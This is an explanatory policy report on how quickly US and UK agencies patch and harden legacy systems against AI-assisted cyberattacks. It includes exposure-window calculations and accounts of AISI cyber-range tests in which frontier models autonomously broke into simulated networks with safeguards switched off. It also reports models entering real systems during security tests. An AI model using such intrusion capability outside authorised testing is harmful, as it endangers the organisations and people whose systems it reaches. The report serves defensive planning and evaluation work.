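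US Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on June 11, 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model had needed only hours, not weeks, to break into nearly all of the country's classified systems. Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more limited account on June 23 (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive systems through Project Glasswing, the company's program for finding flaws in critical software. The model found some vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

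The Express Tribune's subheading on Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) presented Warner's words as the NSA chief's own. In *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, Constantin (2026) was more careful, explaining that this was a test, not an outside breach. *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, treated the news as a warning about old and custom-built systems that are hard to modernize. But neither Warner nor the official is on record saying how old the systems were.

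The official's account is good evidence that AI can quickly find flaws in systems that few outsiders have seen, which is bad for anyone relying on obscurity. But the account doesn't show that old systems have more flaws than new ones. It is also unclear how much access the testers gave the model. Jake Williams, a security expert at IANS, pointed out that an attacker has to get onto a classified network before exploiting anything there.

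Defenders can run the same searches, and they have the source code, which most attackers don't. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets security rules for US civilian federal agencies, got full access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, in June, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). But agencies can lose such access, as parts of the NSA did later that month when the White House restricted the newer Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Finding a flaw first helps only if the agency can then fix it or keep attackers away from it.

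### Protecting a mainframe without replacing it

The imaginary pension office could put a gateway, a small modern computer, in front of its 1970s mainframe. A firewall blocks all connections to the mainframe except those from the gateway. Clerks log in to the gateway with a password and a physical security key. The gateway opens a session on the mainframe, using a long password that no clerk knows, and passes keystrokes and screens between the clerk and the mainframe while recording them. Nobody has to change the COBOL programs, because they receive the same keystrokes as before.

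The office can add other compensating controls in the same way.

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Direct attacks from the internet or from other office computers | Attacks through the gateway |
| Multi-factor login at the gateway | Use of stolen passwords | Misuse of a clerk's computer after the clerk has logged in |
| Filter on the online claim form | Entries designed to crash or trick the old programs | False claims in the correct format |
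| Limit on records viewed per clerk | Bulk copying through a clerk's account | Slow theft, and copying through the nightly batch run |
| Offline backups | Permanent loss of records | Publication or sale of stolen records |

Limiting how many records each clerk can open can greatly slow data theft. If the limit is 200 a day, an attacker who controls one clerk's computer needs 10,000 days to copy 2 million records. With 50 computers, the attacker needs 200 days, which still gives the office a good chance of noticing. But the office can't limit the nightly batch run in the same way, because it has to read every record. An attacker who takes over the account that runs it can copy everything at once, so that account needs the most protection.

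The gateway also has its own flaws and needs patches. Pang and Tanriverdi warn that adding protections to an old system nobody understands can make the whole arrangement more complex and create new weaknesses. Still, a gateway is much easier to patch or replace than a pension system.

There is some evidence that good security controls can partly substitute for new systems. Pang and Tanriverdi used inspectors general's scores for how well each agency managed its security, including access controls, monitoring and training. In agencies with higher scores, they found a weaker link between modernization spending and fewer cases of unauthorized access, lost equipment and attacks that flood a website with traffic. They did not find this for incidents overall.

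Separating networks can also limit the damage from a breach. In November 2026 hackers got into an unclassified network that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use for open-source intelligence, according to *CIA hit by breach of open-source intelligence systems* (Carter, 2026). A person familiar with the breach said it had not affected classified systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*).

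Many agencies still do this work badly. Inspectors general judged the security programs of 15 of 23 civilian agencies ineffective in 2022, according to GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024). Agencies could fix much of this without replacing old code, by training staff, closing unused accounts and monitoring their networks.

### Which hardening needs replacement?

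An agency can usually isolate a core system, require multi-factor login, restrict accounts, monitor use and keep offline backups without replacing the system. It can often encrypt stored records too, because current mainframes can do this without changes to the programs that use the records. It can also fix a flaw in its own COBOL code if someone understands the code well enough to test the change.

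Repairing a working system also carries risks. When the NSA's classified communications network failed in November 2026, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton linked the outage to the patching of PHP, software that runs websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*).

Some weaknesses can be fixed only by replacing at least the faulty part. If a supplier no longer fixes its software, the agency can block known attacks but can't remove the flaw. The Environmental Protection Agency's system, one of several with known vulnerabilities on GAO's 2025 list, has this problem. Other systems can't check who is asking for each record, because every request reaches the database under one shared account. A gateway can check users before they enter the system, but full zero trust requires changes inside it.

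Even then, the agency may not have to rebuild everything. It might move old programs to supported hardware or rewrite only the part that controls access. The slow pace of past full replacements is therefore a fair guide to the speed of hardening only where the weakness runs through the whole system and isolating that system would stop the agency from doing its work. A benefits system that must serve millions of people online may qualify, while one that mostly runs overnight batches probably doesn't.

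## How fast do governments make narrower security fixes?

Agencies can fix many security weaknesses without building a new system, by installing a patch, turning on encryption or changing how staff log in. The US government has records of how long this takes because since 2015 it has set civilian agencies deadlines for such fixes and counted how many agencies met them.

| Order | Deadline | Who met it | Time taken |
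|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger logins (June 2015) | 30 days | 13 of the 24 largest agencies passed the target | Over 80% of users by late October 2015 |
| Patching critical flaws on internet-facing systems (May 2015) | 30 days per flaw | 58% of flaws in the first year, 87% in the second | Median of 16 days, then 6 |
| Removing Kaspersky software (September 2017) | List it in 30 days, start removal in 90 | All 12 agencies that auditors sampled met the 30-day step | About 7 months |
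| Fixing vulnerable network devices (September 2016) | 45 days | 5 of 12 sampled agencies | About 2 years |
| Encrypting email and websites (October 2017) | 90 days to 1 year | 6 of 83 agencies | Unfinished after 19 months |
| Logging network activity (August 2021) | 2 years | 3 of 23 agencies | Order replaced in May 2026 |

### Stronger logins in 2015

After the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) disclosed the theft of its personnel records, the White House budget office (OMB) gave agencies 30 days to tighten security. They had to patch critical flaws, reduce the number of people with administrator powers, and get staff to log in with an identity card or an equally strong method. The share of civilian users with strong logins rose from 42% to 72%, according to the White House's *Strengthening & Enhancing Federal Cybersecurity for the 21st Century*. Among users with administrator powers,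 it rose from 33% to nearly 75%. Defense Daily's *OMB Releases Cyber Sprint Results* reports that OPM reached 97% of all users.

Progress then slowed. Scott (2015), in *Modernizing Federal Cybersecurity*, put the share of users with strong logins at just over 80% in late October. The 30-day push had cut the share without them from 58% to 28%, but over the next three months it fell only about eight points more. The remaining users were probably the hard cases, such as those on old systems that can't read the cards.

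Agencies could move this fast partly because they had already done most of the work. A presidential directive had ordered the cards in 2004, and by 2015 most employees carried one, so many agencies only had to make people use them. The 42% also comes from the last quarterly report before the push, so some of the gain may have come between that report and the start of the push. Counted from the 2004 directive, the change took 11 years, and it came only after a major breach.

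### Patching critical flaws

In May 2015 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued its first binding operational directive, a compulsory order to civilian agencies. DHS was already scanning agencies' internet-facing systems and sending each agency a weekly list of flaws. The directive gave agencies 30 days to fix each critical flaw, where previously they had no deadline. Chris Krebs, then head of DHS's cybersecurity agency, CISA, said in 2019 that the average repair time had fallen from 149 days to 20, according to FedScoop's *Why patch management now takes agencies 20 days instead of 149*.

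GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) gives the figures for each year under the directive.

| Year, from May 21 | Fixed within 30 days | Median days | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 58% | 16 | 53 |
| 2016–17 | 87% | 6 | 18 |
| 2017–18 | 85% | 6 | 13 |
| 2018–19 | 61% | 11 | 34 |

These are some of the best data on government hardening because DHS's own scanners confirmed the repairs. Agencies that need a decade to replace a core system fixed half of their critical internet-facing flaws in under a week.

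DHS officials blamed the poor fourth year on a 35-day government shutdown, which sent home many of the people who install patches. The closure itself can explain only part of the drop. If flaws turned up evenly through the year, 18% of them were found during the shutdown or in the 30 days before it. If agencies had missed the deadline for all of those, the on-time share would have fallen from 85% to about 70%, but it fell to 61%. The backlog after the shutdown may account for the rest, or agencies may have been missing more deadlines anyway.

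The averages are two to three times the medians because a few flaws stayed open for a very long time. Over the four years, agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 critical flaws within 30 days, and the other 1,100 or so stayed open longer. Equifax would also have had a good median despite its one forgotten application.

In April 2019, CISA halved the time limit for fixing critical flaws to 15 days and added a 30-day limit for the next most serious group. FedTech's *DHS Order Requires Agencies More Quickly Patch Critical IT Vulnerabilities* (2019) reports that, within weeks, a CISA official said average repair times already beat both limits. But that average covered only flaws that agencies had closed, so it left out the slow ones that were still open. The record looks worse when measured by agency. MeriTalk reports that only 52% of agencies fixed their serious flaws on time in fiscal year 2018.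 DHS's goal had been 80%, and it lowered the next year's goal to 70%.

### When a fix needs more than a patch

In September 2016 DHS gave agencies 45 days to protect firewalls and other network devices against newly discovered hacking tools. Agencies had dealt with about half of the devices after six months. They reported finishing the rest in October 2018, nearly two years late, bringing the total secured to more than 11,000. Some devices were so old that agencies had to replace them, and others were doing work that was hard to interrupt.

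The order to remove products made by Kaspersky, a Russian security company, went much better. Within seven months, every agency had reported either removing the products or never having had any. The order was easy to obey, since 10 of the 12 agencies in GAO's sample found nothing to remove. For both orders, CISA relied on the agencies' own reports because its scanners can't check inside their networks.

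Agencies carried out most of the October 2017 directive on email and websites, but few met every requirement, which makes it look like the worst failure of the group. The directive required agencies to encrypt connections to their public websites, encrypt email in transit, and tell other mail servers to reject messages falsely claiming to come from the agency. After about five months, three of 83 agencies had met every requirement then due. After a year, six had. The total was still six in May 2019, because three more agencies had qualified and three had slipped back. By then, agencies had carried out each requirement on between 83% and 99% of the sites and mail domains it applied to.

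Both results are right, and the gap is mostly arithmetic. One agency in the sample had two email domains and ten web hosts, while another had 262 and 2,848. Suppose each domain and host has a 99.9% chance of being set up correctly, independently of the others. The small agency then complies fully with probability 0.999¹², or about 99%, and the large one with probability 0.999³¹¹⁰, or about 4%, even though both are equally careful. The number of fully compliant agencies is therefore weak evidence of effort. It is still a fair measure of exposure, since an attacker can search for the one host an agency missed.

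Suppliers also delayed the work. More than 50 agencies used email services that didn't let them switch off an outdated form of encryption. DHS gave those agencies a temporary exception in September 2018, seven months after the deadline, and the first supplier began retiring the old encryption in February 2019.

### The list of exploited flaws

Attackers use only a small share of the flaws that researchers publish. In November 2021 CISA began a list of known exploited vulnerabilities (flaws attackers have already used) and ordered agencies to fix everything on it. Agencies had two weeks to fix the 2021 flaws on the first list and six months for older ones, according to CISA's *DHS Binding Operational Directive 22-01* (2022). They had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that nobody penalized them for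 missing a deadline.

Two years later a CISA official, Eric Goldstein, told Congress that agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of listed flaws, and that the share exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% (The Record's *CISA*). The drop was 31% among local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, according to SecurityWeek. These percentages are hard to use without a starting level, because a fall from 50% to 14% and a fall from 5% to 1.4% are both 72%.

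Agencies might have fixed these flaws quickly without an order, because flaws that attackers are using make the news. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* reports that the security ratings company Bitsight found organizations of all kinds fixed critical flaws on the list 2.6 times faster than other critical flaws, which publicity could explain. Bitsight's other comparison is better evidence of the order's effect, because it covers the same flaws in organizations that had to obey CISA and organizations that didn't. Federal agencies were 63% more likely to meet CISA's deadlines than other organizations, about 40% of which met them (Proteus Cyber's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs*). If both figures use the same measure, the federal rate was about 65%. Compulsory deadlines seem to help even without penalties, though by that estimate agencies still missed about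 a third of them.

More recent figures are worse. Verizon's 2026 data breach report found that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. These figures cover organizations in general, so they don't show that federal agencies slowed down. But CISA officials cited the figures as a sign that defenders were struggling to keep up, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

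### The three-day rule

On June 10, 2026 CISA replaced its earlier patching orders with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. CISA (2026) gave AI as one reason, because it may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. Agencies now have to ask four questions about each flaw:

- Can someone reach the affected machine from the public internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
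- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the machine, or only partial control?

Depending on the answers, the agency has three, 14 or 60 days to fix the flaw, or can wait until the machine's next major upgrade. A flaw that meets all four tests gets three days. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* reports that Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said three of the four would be enough, but most other accounts mention only flaws that meet all four.

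Suppose the imaginary pension office learns that attackers are using a flaw in the software behind its online claim form. The office has three days to fix it because the form is public, the attack is automated, and it gives the attacker full control of the server. The same software also runs on a training server that only staff can reach. Because that server isn't public, the office may have longer to fix it. Taking the claim form off the internet can also change its deadline, so the directive in effect lets the office use isolation, a compensating control, to get more time.

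In the most urgent cases the agency also has to check whether someone has already broken in, since a patch doesn't remove an intruder. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out CISA's suggested timetable, which starts when a flaw goes on the list. Staff decide within two hours whether the flaw requires this check. In the first day they copy evidence from the machine's memory, which switching it off would erase, and then install the patch. They analyze the evidence on the second day and finish a report by the end of the third.

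CISA expects agencies to find the time for this by letting minor flaws wait. At one large agency it studied, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day limit, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. This is sensible, but a flaw that needs a skilled human attacker today could become one that an AI agent can exploit alone, and the agency would then have to fix it sooner. FedRAMP, the program that certifies cloud services for federal use, has dealt with this by telling suppliers to assume that attackers can automate any attack unless there is evidence that they can't (FedRAMP (2026)).

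Agencies had 60 days to rewrite their policies and have 180 days, until December 7, 2026, to start meeting the new limits, including a three-day repair deadline. That is quick by government standards, and the directive sped up other changes too. FedRAMP had planned to make similar rules compulsory for cloud suppliers in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028, but moved the start to December 7, 2026, and the end of the grace period to March 7, 2027.

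People who know the work disagree about whether three days is realistic. Butera said agencies would manage it, and that CISA had chosen three days over 24 hours for that reason. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list at CISA, doubted in a LinkedIn post that more than a hundred agencies could keep that pace, and expected three-day deadlines to come up often, according to CyberScoop. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, called the limits "bordering on unrealistic". It added that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch, or attacks that start before CISA lists a flaw. In the best years of the older data, agencies fixed half of all critical flaws within six days, so three days looks possible for a few flaws that everyone treats as urgent. But even in those years, they needed more than 30 days for about one flaw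 in seven.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Agencies had an early test of the three-day limit in October 2026. On October 21, the developers of PHP, the language behind most of the world's websites, released fixes for two flaws that let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* that CISA put both flaws on its list on the evening of Monday, October 26 and told agencies to patch them by Thursday.

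How many agencies made it isn't publicly known, nor is the number of federal systems that use PHP. The best available figure covers the whole internet. Owners patched more than 10 million of 42 million publicly reachable PHP services (about 24%) in the first six days. If they kept patching the same share of the remaining services each day, half of the 42 million would be patched after about 15 days. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because owners patch the easy machines first and millions of sites run versions so old that their owners probably can't update them.

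Dozens of governments and companies dealt with the flaws faster by taking their websites offline until they could patch. CISA advised doing this where a patch had to wait. An agency can disconnect a server in minutes, so it can end the exposure very quickly if it can do without the service for a few days. Attackers did not target slower organizations as heavily as many had feared. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that nobody had seen mass exploitation by October 27.

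Even CISA may have trouble telling how well agencies are doing. GAO has asked it to correct problems with the data from the program it uses to monitor their networks. GAO also asked for guidance on capabilities that agencies have yet to adopt, and CISA had still not issued it in May 2026.

### Changes that touch every system

The slowest hardening jobs are those that reach into every part of an agency. Four of them have had government-wide deadlines.

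The first is event logging, which means recording network activity so that staff can spot intruders and later trace what they did. In August 2021, after the SolarWinds attack, OMB gave agencies two years to reach its most advanced logging level. Twenty of 23 agencies missed the deadline, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026), and GAO found that 17 of them had not even reached the basic level. Storing so much data was expensive, and many agencies lacked the tools to analyze it.

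OMB withdrew the order in May 2026. According to CyberScoop, the White House said the order had improved agencies' basic abilities but had also created red tape. Under OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), agencies should instead focus on logs that let them watch the network in real time and investigate intrusions. The new deadlines are counted from the date CISA publishes a technical design, which was expected by late August, according to GuidePoint Security's *OMB M-26-14*. Five years after the first order, agencies were starting on a second timetable. The new approach is probably better, because saving logs doesn't make an agency safer if nobody reads them.

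Agencies seem to have done much better on zero trust, the design that checks users at every step. In January 2022 OMB gave them until the end of September 2024 to complete a list of actions, such as encrypting internal traffic and adopting logins that resist phishing. In the month of the deadline, the federal chief information officer, Clare Martorana, said the large agencies had finished more than 90% of them. Yet eight of the 11 systems that GAO singled out in 2025 still could not support zero trust, so agencies can complete nearly every action OMB asked for and still leave out the systems that matter most. They have until 2033 to finish.

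IPv6 is a newer format for internet addresses, introduced because the old one was running out. Moving to it is only partly a security measure, but it shows how long agencies take to change something that every device uses. In 2005, OMB first told agencies to prepare their main networks by June 2008. A second order set deadlines for 2012 and 2014. A third, in November 2020, called for 20% of devices on federal networks to use only IPv6 by September 2023, 50% a year later and 80% by September 2025. The 20% target fell 15 years after the original deadline. By 2020, the Defense Department had already abandoned two attempts. The old addresses kept working throughout, so agencies that did nothing suffered no visible harm.

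The move to quantum-resistant encryption could be harder still. A large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that now protects most internet traffic. A 2022 presidential memo set 2035 as the goal for moving federal systems to methods that would resist such a computer, and the first official standards for those methods appeared in August 2024. The White House estimated the cost for civilian agencies at $7.1 billion over ten years. So far agencies have spent most of their effort listing where they use the old encryption, which is often hidden in purchased products and in programs that nobody has opened for years. Agencies also have until January 2030 to support the current version of the protocol that secures web connections.

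The exposure window for this threat has already opened, because a spy can copy encrypted data now and read it when the computer exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca puts the problem as an inequality. If data must stay secret for *x* years, the change takes *y* years, and the computer is *z* years away, then some secrets will leak whenever

*x* + *y* > *z*.

If tax records must stay private for 20 years and agencies finish in 2035, nine years from now, then *x* + *y* is 29 years. The plan protects all the records only if nobody builds such a computer before 2055. Finishing five years sooner would move that date to 2050.

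### The same pattern in Britain

In 2022 the British government set targets to greatly strengthen its critical functions against cyberattack by 2025 and to make every public body able to withstand known kinds of attack by 2030. The National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that independent reviews of 58 critical systems had found serious gaps. Departments were also running at least 228 legacy systems. The government did not know how vulnerable these were, and about half had no fully funded plan to fix them. A third of the government's cybersecurity jobs were vacant or filled by temporary staff. A separate official review estimated that 28% of central government's systems were legacy systems in 2024, up from 26% the year before, so systems were aging faster than departments could replace them.

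In January 2026 the government published a new plan, backed by £210 million, and conceded that it would not meet the 2030 target. A month later it reported progress on narrower work. A central service now scans about 6,000 public bodies for known weaknesses, tells the owners what it finds and follows up until they fix it. The government said the service had cut the median time to fix serious faults in the records that direct people to the right website from about 50 days to eight, and that the median for other flaws had fallen from 53 days to 32.

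The British figures come from the department that runs the service and cover only flaws that a scanner can detect from outside, but they closely resemble the American results after 2015. In both countries, repair times for some flaws fell by more than half once a central office looked for the flaws itself and pressed the systems' owners to fix them. Neither government had to replace old systems to achieve this, but neither has made similar progress on goals as broad as "resilience".

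### Has AI sped up repair too?

After a flaw is discovered, someone has to write and release a fix. Each agency then has to find its affected machines, test the fix, install it and check for intruders. AI has clearly sped up the discovery of flaws, and it can also write fixes quickly. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, a US defense research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software and correctly patched 43 of them, averaging 45 minutes per task.

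There is little sign so far that the later steps have become faster. Verizon's figures for 2025 were worse, and faster discovery of flaws may be one cause. Suppose an agency can test and install 1,000 patches a week. It keeps up if it receives 900, but if AI helps researchers find more flaws and the number rises to 1,200, the backlog grows by 200 a week. After six months, 5,200 patches are waiting, and a new patch at the end of the line waits more than five weeks, even if AI wrote it in an hour.

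The agency can protect itself by installing the most urgent patches first. If 1% of patches are urgent, that is 12 a week, and staff can install those immediately, however long the backlog gets. The average repair time would keep rising, but staff would fix the most dangerous flaws faster than before. The time taken to fix three-day flaws will therefore be a better way to judge the new CISA directive than any overall average.

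The White House's Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which dates from July 2026, could help with the early steps by reducing duplicate reports of the same flaw and helping suppliers decide which reports to deal with first. It can't install patches on an agency's servers or tell the agency which of its machines run PHP.

AI could also help with that work by searching networks for forgotten machines and running the tests that make administrators hesitate to patch. An agency using AI this way might raise its 1,000 patches a week to 1,200 and stop falling behind. Verizon's data end in 2025, before the strongest current models came out, so they don't show whether any organizations have stopped falling behind since then.

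## What does the record predict about defenders and attackers in the AI era?

In their best years, US agencies fixed half their critical internet-facing flaws within six days, but the systems on GAO's list would take about 11 years to replace at the rate so far. Whether either speed is enough depends on how soon attackers can use what AI makes possible.

### How attack tools improved in 2026

AISI tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that the models try to break into. The Last Ones imitates a small, weakly defended company. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and would take people about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with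 16 for the next best model. It failed on Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system, but The Decoder reports that a later version of Mythos solved that range in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It had stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Constantin also reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI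 had not seen on its ranges before. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

AISI also estimates the longest hacking tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by how long human experts need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models have since beaten that trend. If the length keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow about 34-fold in two years. Nobody knows whether it will, but an agency that spends two years building protections against today's attackers should expect to face stronger ones when it finishes.

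### What the tests leave out

No security team was defending Zero Energy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The results therefore don't show that an ordinary user could break into a real company with the public version.

The missing defenders matter because even a fast attack takes time. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a team that found and removed every intruder within five hours would have stopped all 12 runs. A team that needed 15 hours would have stopped only about half. A real attacker could spend another $168 to try again, and might move more slowly to avoid notice, which there was no reason to do on AISI's ranges in April. Still, good monitoring would make such attacks much harder, and most large US agencies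 missed their deadline for the logging it requires.

Other features of the tests may make the models look weaker than they are. In April, AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who paid for more tokens might have done better.

Results on real systems are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests of models on real software and hardware. The success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". During the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got into real outside systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most cases they used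 basic methods, such as reusing exposed login details. AI can clearly exploit weak defenses outside a simulation, but it is much less certain how it would do against a hardened network with alert staff.

### How much warning do defenders get?

For a patch, the warning time is the gap between the release of a fix and the first attacks. In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said this gap had already shrunk to days and that it expected AI to shorten it further by 2027. The PHP flaws of October 2026 are consistent with this, as attackers were trying to exploit them within five days of the fixes' release.

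Defenders can get more warning of a new kind of attack. The warning period starts when someone shows that a model can carry out the attack and ends when attackers have an equally capable model. AI companies try to stop criminals from using their best models, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without safeguards. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

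GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If the same lag applies, attackers will have an open model of similar ability between mid-March and mid-June 2027. That forecast is uncertain, because AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the big jumps of 2026. Attackers may also get illicit access to closed models sooner.

Officials have made similar forecasts. On June 22, 2026, the cybersecurity agency heads of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) predicted that AI would transform both attack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, they expected some breaches whatever organizations did, and advised getting the basics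 right and preparing to contain the damage.

The forecast looked doubtful at first, because software makers were releasing patches at record rates by September but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Experts still saw no matching rise in exploitation in early November (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining hacking software made for security testers with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

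So the change began within months, although the NCSC's phrase doesn't indicate how large it was. These attackers exploited no new weaknesses. Ordinary hardening would have stopped many of the attacks, and the affected organizations had needed it before AI arrived.

*Cyber chief*, a November announcement from the NCSC, gave a slightly longer timeline for the most serious targets, warning of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

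### Calculating the exposure window

Let *D* be the time defenders need to finish a change and *L* the warning they have before attackers gain the capability, both counted from the day defenders learn of the threat. The exposure window is then

*W* = max(0, *D* − *L*).

Suppose the imaginary pension office needs ten days to install a patch, and attackers need four days to work out how to exploit the flaw. The office is exposed for six days. If it installs the patch in three days, the window of exposure is zero. When attackers find the flaw first, *L* is negative, and the window includes the time before the office knew about the flaw.

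The next table applies the formula to past cases. For patches, the short warning is zero and the long one is five days, as in the PHP case. For everything else, the short warning is six months, close to the lag of open models, and the long one is the NCSC's two years.

| Change | Past case or estimate | Time needed | Window with short warning | Window with long warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | US agencies, critical flaws, 2016–18 (median) | 6 days | 6 days | 1 day |
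| Patch | All organizations, known exploited flaws, 2025 (median) | 43 days | 43 days | 38 days |
| Agency-wide protection | Strong logins, 2015, first 80% of users | About 5 months | None | None |
| Agency-wide protection | Fixing network devices, 2016–18 | About 2 years | 18 months | None |
| Repair of core systems | Year-2000 work | 2.6 years | 2.1 years | 0.6 years |
| Core replacement | GAO's 2019 list (median) | 11 years | 10.5 years | 9 years |
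| Core replacement | Estimate with AI and a determined agency | 3 to 6 years | 2.5 to 5.5 years | 1 to 4 years |

The choice of reference class matters most for agency-wide protections. With six months' warning, most users would be protected in time if the work went as it did for the 2015 logins, but agencies would be exposed for a year and a half if it went as it did for the network devices. The logins are the better guide when staff already have most of what they need, as they did with identity cards, and the devices are better when an agency has to find and replace old equipment.

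Core replacement leaves a window of at least a year in every row. An agency whose security depends on replacing a core system therefore needs compensating controls in the meantime, even if AI makes the replacement unusually fast.

Even short patch windows add up over a year. If the pension office faces 20 urgent flaws a year and each leaves it exposed for six days, it could be exposed for 120 days. CISA's three-day limit would reduce this but not to zero, because CISA lists a flaw only after attackers have started using it. With the PHP flaws, an agency that patched on the last permitted day was patching eight days after the fixes came out. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organizations to patch within hours and to expose less to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Exposing less is easier, since a server that nobody outside can reach has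 few flaws that need urgent patching.

A median also doesn't show how long the slowest systems take. The share of systems still unprotected when attackers arrive is exp(−*λL*), according to the constant-rate formula used for GAO's list.

| Rate | Unprotected after six months | Unprotected after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements on GAO's list (*λ* = 0.063) | 97% | 88% |
| Year-2000 repairs (*λ* = 1.22) | 54% | 9% |

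With two years' warning, a government working at the year-2000 rate would have one system in 11 left to protect, while one working at the replacement rate would have hardly started. The year-2000 rate is the better guide where programmers can fix a known weakness in the existing code, but it came from an all-out effort that agencies could not keep up for long.

AI can change both how long defenders take and how soon attackers gain a capability. If it halved the two years that the network devices took, the 18-month window would shrink to six months. But if the same progress also gave attackers the capability after three months instead of six, the window would be nine months. AI has so far done less to speed up patch installation, which accounts for much of the delay, so defenders can't assume that better models will shorten the window.

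### Can institutions become faster?

Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in hacking and nine that defenders do, then considers how AI would affect each. Lohn concludes that the subject has too many parts for one answer. The arguments for attackers include defenders' heavier bureaucracy, defenders' need for reliability and attackers' freedom to choose when to strike. The arguments for defenders include their ability to design and monitor their own networks and to recover from an attack.

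Governments can redesign the bureaucracy that slows defenders, unlike most of the attackers' advantages, such as choosing when to strike. HMRC cut its usual paperwork to a minimum when it built the furlough scheme, and CISA now lets staff put off fixing minor flaws so that they can fix urgent ones. The time defenders need therefore depends partly on policy. But governments have mostly made such changes in emergencies, and some of the rules they suspended were there to prevent fraud and mistakes.

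Murphy and Stone are less hopeful, because an organization will move faster only if it wants to. They find that many companies sharply increase security spending only after a successful attack. In the British survey they cite, 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor login and 19% had given staff security training in the past year. Matching today's best defenders would not be enough, since AI will let attackers exploit flaws sooner than they do now. On this view, a bank or technology company could become almost impossible to hack while a neglected organization becomes less safe every year.

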